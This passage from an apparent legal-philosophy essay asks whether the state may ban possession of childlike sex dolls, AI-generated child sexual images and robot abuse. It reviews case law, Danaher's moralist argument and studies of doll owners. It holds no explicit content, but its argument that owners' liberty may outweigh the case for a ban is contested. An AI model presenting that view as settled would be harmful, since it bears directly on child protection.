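*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this to the home. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Osborne's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The court replied that Ohio wanted to protect the children in such pictures by destroying the market for them, not to improve Osborne's mind. It found that the state could reasonably expect demand to fall if possession was a crime.

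A defender of the liberty argument can accept *Osborne*, because somebody else is involved even when a man looks at the photographs alone. The child may never learn that he has them, but he is using a record of a crime against that child. If he bought the photographs, he also helped to pay for the crime. The point about payment is weaker if he found them in a skip, but most people would think the child still has a claim against his keeping them.

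Almost none of this applies when no real child is involved. In 1996 Congress banned sexual images that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made by abusing a child.

The government had argued that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children. The court answered that the government couldn't ban speech fit for adults just because it might fall into children's hands. The government also argued that the images encouraged paedophiles to act, but the court found that it had shown only a remote connection between virtual images and abuse. The government's third argument was that a ban would help eliminate the market for real images. The court found this implausible, since few people would risk prison for abusing a child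 if a computer could produce a substitute. Finally, the government said that realistic fakes would make real cases hard to prove, and the court replied that the government couldn't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

The court did not rule on innocent photographs of real children that have been altered to look sexual, but it noted that such images affect the interests of real children. The same reasoning could apply to dolls. Wilson says that buyers can have them made to order, and if a man ordered one with the face of his neighbour's daughter, the girl and her parents would have a complaint that doesn't depend on any theory about how dolls affect their users.

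Congress tried again in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. Prosecutors used it against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin. They say he used Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures, to make realistic sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images. The government concedes that the images in the charges don't depict any real child.

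In 2025 a district judge dismissed the possession charge but let stand the charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor. The government appealed and lost on 25 August 2026. According to the appeal court's opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), *Stanley* depended on where the man kept the material, not on what it showed, and in 2002 the Supreme Court had already rejected all the government's reasons for an exception.

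The judges followed these precedents despite "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 ruling to pictures that people can no longer tell from photographs. Two of the three wrote separately to say that guidance from the Supreme Court would be useful. But the judges also noticed that the government had mostly repeated its old arguments. The Supreme Court had left room for a ban if someone could show "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, and the government hadn't done so.

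The protection is narrow. The court decided only whether the government could punish Anderegg for having the images at home, and he still faces trial on the other charges. In Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man argued that the Constitution protected him from conviction for receiving obscene anime images, since they showed no real children, but another appeals court rejected his argument. So an American may have a right to keep at home a picture that he had no right to receive.

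*Stanley* doesn't clearly protect the owner of a doll. The case was about a person's freedom to read and watch what he likes, and a state could argue that using a doll is conduct rather than speech. If the home matters most, as the judges in *Anderegg* thought, the owner has a better case. But the home can't be all that matters, or the Court would have decided *Osborne* the other way. In an earlier paper, Danaher thought that free speech might protect robots in the United States as it protects virtual images, though he doubted that this would be a good moral argument.

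### Danaher's argument for a ban

That earlier paper appeared in 2014, before any of the laws in the table except the old British ones. Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, asks whether the law may forbid these acts even if they harm nobody. The first act involves a robot that signals refusal, and the second a robot that looks and behaves like a child. His argument is short:

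1. The criminal law may properly regulate morally wrong conduct even if it has no harmful effects on others. He calls this the moralistic premise.
2. Purely robotic acts of rape and child sexual abuse are wrong in a way that the criminal law may properly regulate. This is the wrongness premise.
3. So the criminal law may properly regulate them.

By "purely robotic" he means that the act doesn't change how likely the user is to do the same to a human. He also assumes that the robot has no moral status. This makes his case much like that of the man who beats his robot at home. The restriction is useful because it rules out arguments that rely on an unstated fear of future victims.

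Danaher borrows the moralistic premise from Wall, who thinks the law may concern itself with a person's character, and from Duff, who thinks it may deal with public wrongs. He doesn't try to prove the premise himself. He says he has a lot of sympathy for the liberal theories that reject both views, and his case is only tentative, so other considerations could override it. A reader who isn't persuaded by Wall or Duff therefore has no reason to accept his conclusion.

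Danaher begins his defence of the wrongness premise with an easy case. In *R v Shivpuri*, an English court convicted a man of an attempted drugs offence because he believed he was carrying an illegal drug, although the powder was harmless vegetable matter. Similarly, Danaher says, someone who uses a lifelike robot believing it is a real child has tried to abuse a child, and the law may punish him. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to a man who knows he is using a robot.

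For that man, Danaher turns to the ethics of video games. Players routinely kill one another on screen and few people mind, but games that reward sexual violence have provoked outrage and bans. If that outrage is justified, Danaher thinks it is a small step to condemn similar acts with a robot, since the user performs them in the real world rather than through a character on a screen.

He wants to show that such acts damage the user's moral character, but this is hard to reconcile with his restriction to purely robotic acts. If using the robot made a man more callous towards children, we would expect it to affect how he treats them sooner or later, and then the act wouldn't be purely robotic. The damage would have to stay entirely within what the user feels and imagines. It could, which is consistent with Sparrow's view that a person can be cruel without hurting anybody, but that would be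 a strange sort of damage for a court to measure.

The philosopher Morgan Luck has also questioned the comparison with games, arguing that either virtual murder and virtual child abuse are both permissible or neither is. One answer is that most players who shoot someone on screen have no wish to kill anybody, whereas a person normally wants a childlike sex doll because of a sexual interest in children. That answer applies to most gamers, but not to the man who bought a humanoid to hear it beg. So if Danaher's argument works, it probably applies to some people who beat robots too, which is a reason to examine it carefully.

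### Can unclear evidence favour a ban?

In reality, a childlike robot might affect real children, a possibility Danaher discusses later in the paper. He expects the evidence about such effects to be ambiguous, and suggests that this ambiguity may tip the balance towards making the robots illegal. This seems backwards at first, because people usually think unclear evidence is a reason not to punish someone.

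His reasoning depends on his earlier argument. If the act is wrong in itself, there is some reason to forbid it before anyone looks at its effects. Clear evidence that the robots prevent abuse could outweigh this reason, but the evidence is unclear, so the reason still holds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every thousand dolls are equally likely to cause five additional cases of abuse or to prevent five, so that on average they make no difference. Someone who starts with Danaher's premises still considers the act wrong, so he favours a ban. Someone who starts with Mill's presumption opposes one because he still values the owner's liberty and also objects to the intrusion of searching people's homes. The two agree about the evidence. Its ambiguity therefore gives no support to a ban for anyone who has not already accepted the moralistic premise.

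However, if the dolls might cause five more cases or make no difference, but would never prevent any, their average effect is harmful. Feinberg held that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify a prohibition, and that the value of the risky conduct also matters. Sexual abuse of a child is about as grave as any harm, and most people place little value on the freedom to own one of these dolls. A liberal could therefore accept weaker evidence for banning them than for banning motorcycles, for example.

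He would still need some reason to think the dolls do more harm than good. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the dolls might prevent abuse.

### Could dolls prevent abuse?

In July 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that childlike robots might help people who are attracted to children, as methadone helps people addicted to heroin. If he were right, a ban would leave some children less safe.

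Danaher takes up Arkin's idea in his 2019 paper, where he says he is partly arguing against his own earlier view that governments should allow experiments with a new technology whose social effects are uncertain, rather than ban it too early. He describes a scale of options in which a government can encourage a technology, leave it alone, tolerate it cautiously while learning more, discourage it as many countries discourage smoking, or ban it. He thinks there is good reason to ban childlike robots unless a test of Arkin's idea has a reasonable prospect of success, and he concludes that it probably doesn't.

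He gives two kinds of reason, one about human psychology and one about the limits of science. To test the robots' effects properly, researchers would have to give them to some people with a sexual interest in children, withhold them from others, and follow both groups for years. Participants would have good reason to hide any offence. If the robots increased offending, researchers would find out only because children had been abused.

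That is a strong argument against the trial, but it is harder to use in support of a ban, because researchers can't safely test whether the robots encourage abuse either. If the lack of a safe test counts against people who hope that the robots help, it should also count against people who claim to know that the robots cause harm. Danaher can reply that he doesn't need to know whether they cause harm, because he already thinks that they are wrong. He is still uncertain enough to describe what a cautious experimental approach might look like, though he thinks that governments should be extremely careful.

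He also doesn't limit enforcement to prison. He concedes that the harm principle "may have some merit" if it applies only to criminal prohibitions, and points out that governments use taxes and licences to discourage many things they don't forbid. This makes his moralism easier to accept, but it doesn't help justify the German or Australian laws, which threaten owners with prison.

The legal scholar Bela Chatterjee bases her case for new offences on harm instead. In *Child sex dolls and robots* (2020), she argues that the British framework for protecting children doesn't deal properly with these objects. The existing law supports her claim. It punishes a man who orders a doll from China but not one who builds the same doll in his garage, which makes little sense if the purpose is to protect children. Parliament also passed the customs rule to keep indecent goods out of the country, not to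 protect children.

A harm-based case fits the liberty argument much better than Danaher's does, because it requires the state to point to somebody who needs protection. It also requires more proof, since the gap in the law is a good reason to extend an existing ban only if that ban protects children.

### What studies of doll owners have found

The little research that exists can't settle whether childlike sex dolls cause or prevent abuse. In 2019 Rick Brown and Jane Shelling reviewed the evidence for the Australian Institute of Criminology. They found no evidence that the dolls have a therapeutic benefit, and thought it reasonable to suspect that using one could increase the risk of offending. But they relied largely on studies of pornography and other offending, because hardly anyone had studied the dolls.

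Craig Harper and Rebecca Lievesley of Nottingham Trent University addressed the question more directly. For *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (2022), they surveyed fewer than a hundred people who were attracted to children and compared the thirty or so who owned a childlike doll with the rest. This was sensible, because comparing the owners with the general public would mostly have shown that people who buy these dolls are attracted to children.

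The study found that owners were less preoccupied with sex and reported less arousal at hypothetical scenarios of abuse, as Arkin might have hoped. But they also reported more sexually objectifying behaviour and expected more enjoyment from sexual contact with a child. Either side of the debate over a ban could therefore quote the study selectively.

Neither half would be strong evidence. The researchers measured everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether owning a doll had changed anybody. People with milder urges may be content with a doll, or people with a stronger wish for contact may be more likely to buy one. The participants were anonymous volunteers describing themselves, and an owner who fears a ban has a reason to make dolls sound harmless. Most importantly, the study measured thoughts and feelings rather than offences.

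A larger survey by Harper, Lievesley and a colleague compared more than a hundred sex doll owners with a similar number of non-owners. The owners did not report a greater inclination towards sexual aggression. However, the survey sampled doll owners in general, so it provides little evidence about the people these laws target.

Police evidence seems more alarming, but police mostly meet doll owners who are suspects or offenders, because those are the people whose homes they search. Turner had tens of thousands of indecent images, and the UK government says that police come across dolls while investigating suspected child abusers and monitoring registered sex offenders. Police are much less likely to search the home of a doll owner with no criminal record.

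Researchers have studied images for longer and run into similar difficulties. The judges in *Anderegg* looked at some of this work and called the results inconclusive. A 2021 study by the federal sentencing commission found that 43.9% of people convicted of possessing child pornography had also engaged in what the commission called aggravating conduct, before or at the same time. In an earlier report, the commission said that most research doesn't suggest that viewing such material causes people to commit sex offences if they have no other risk factors. Both findings could be true, since a man's sexual interest in children might lead him to collect images and to abuse a child.

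The charities that support the British bill know that the evidence is thin. The NSPCC, which campaigns against child abuse, says that there is "no comprehensive evidence" that dolls prevent offences against children, and warns that using them "could risk" desensitising adults. By this standard, opponents of the bill must prove that dolls help, while its supporters have to show only that dolls might do harm. That caution is reasonable for charities that protect children, but a government should need stronger evidence of harm before it imprisons owners.

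A government could at least collect evidence on the effects of a ban. Germany and Australia banned possession in different years, and Britain may soon follow, so researchers could compare offences before and after each ban with those in countries that had none. The comparison would be difficult because few people own these dolls and most abuse is never reported to the police. But such a study would put no child at risk, unlike the trial that Arkin's idea would require.

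### Would the same reasons justify a ban on beating robots?

Someone who accepts the liberty argument can say that Germany and Australia were wrong to pass these laws, at least in banning possession, and the evidence doesn't clearly contradict this view. He could still support court orders against convicted offenders and bans on making and selling the dolls, which can be enforced without searching anyone's bedroom.

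Even if the laws are justified, supporters of a law against beating robots would have to show that the same reasons apply to the man with his humanoid, and some of the most important ones don't.

Because a childlike sex doll has one obvious purpose, a legislator can forbid the object itself. The Australian offence depends on what the doll resembles and what it is probably for, so police who find one during a lawful search don't need to know what the owner did with it or what he was thinking. But a humanoid robot might cook, carry the shopping and help an old man out of bed. Owning one isn't suspicious, so a ban would have to cover what the owner does to it, which is much harder to police. The nearest equivalent to a doll law would be a ban on selling robots designed to reward cruelty.

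It is also more reasonable to intervene early when children are at risk. Unlike most adults, a small child often can't recognise abuse, resist it or report it, and a man who is sexually attracted to children has no lawful way to act on this with anyone. A man who likes hitting things can join a boxing club, where his opponent has agreed to the fight and can hit back. His girlfriend may also need protection from him, but beating a machine is weaker evidence of a wish to hurt her than having a childlike sex doll is of a sexual interest in children.

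The German, Australian and British measures cover only dolls that resemble children, so the owner of an adult doll may imagine whatever he likes with it. If legislators were simply punishing people for what they like to imagine, we might expect them to have also banned robotic rape, which Danaher treated the same way as robotic child abuse.

Legislators sometimes interfere with victimless conduct at home even when it does not concern children. Since 6 November 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess certain pornographic images of adults, including realistic depictions of strangulation. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the maximum sentence as two years, and notes that the offence covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person would take to show somebody real. For images of adults pretending to be under 16, it gives a maximum of three years. All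 these images may show consenting adults or people who do not exist.

The minister responsible said that the government wasn't "criminalising harmless sexual preferences". She argued that pornography shapes what people, especially the young, think a healthy relationship looks like (Wells, *UK government to ban porn depicting strangulation and incest from November*). A review had found that depictions of choking were "rife" on popular sites and mentioned a boy of 14 who had asked a teacher how to choke girls during sex.

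This is an indirect-harm argument about adults as well as children, and someone who wants to protect robots could use it too. If a government may forbid a man to keep a film of simulated strangulation because such films make real strangulation seem normal, perhaps it may also forbid him to strangle a humanoid robot. He might even learn more from strangling the robot than from watching the film, since he would be using his own hands.

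The comparison works better for a recording than for the act itself. Millions of people can watch a film, and the government worries mainly about what they learn from it. That gives the government a reason to act against the sites that distribute the film and, less directly, against the people who keep copies. A man who beats his robot unseen could influence only himself, and there is little evidence that he does. If he filmed the beating and sold the film, the comparison would be much closer.

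Another exception in the same Act also helps the owner. A person charged with possessing an image has a defence if it shows himself and the act inflicted no harm on anyone without consent. A couple may therefore keep a film of themselves that would be illegal to possess if it showed strangers. Parliament evidently thought there was less reason to interfere with people's own harmless conduct than with their collecting images of other people's. A man who beats an unfeeling robot also harms nobody without consent.

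Some supporters of the doll laws would probably keep them even if good studies showed that dolls reduced abuse, because they think a decent society shouldn't tolerate such things. Barnardo's, another children's charity, says that the dolls "have no place in our society". Many people who otherwise reject legal moralism will find this view attractive. Anyone who would keep the ban despite such evidence is relying on Danaher's first premise and should defend it openly, as Feinberg demanded of people who punish unwitnessed, harmless acts. They would also have to explain to the parents of a child whom the dolls might have protected why the ban was worth it.
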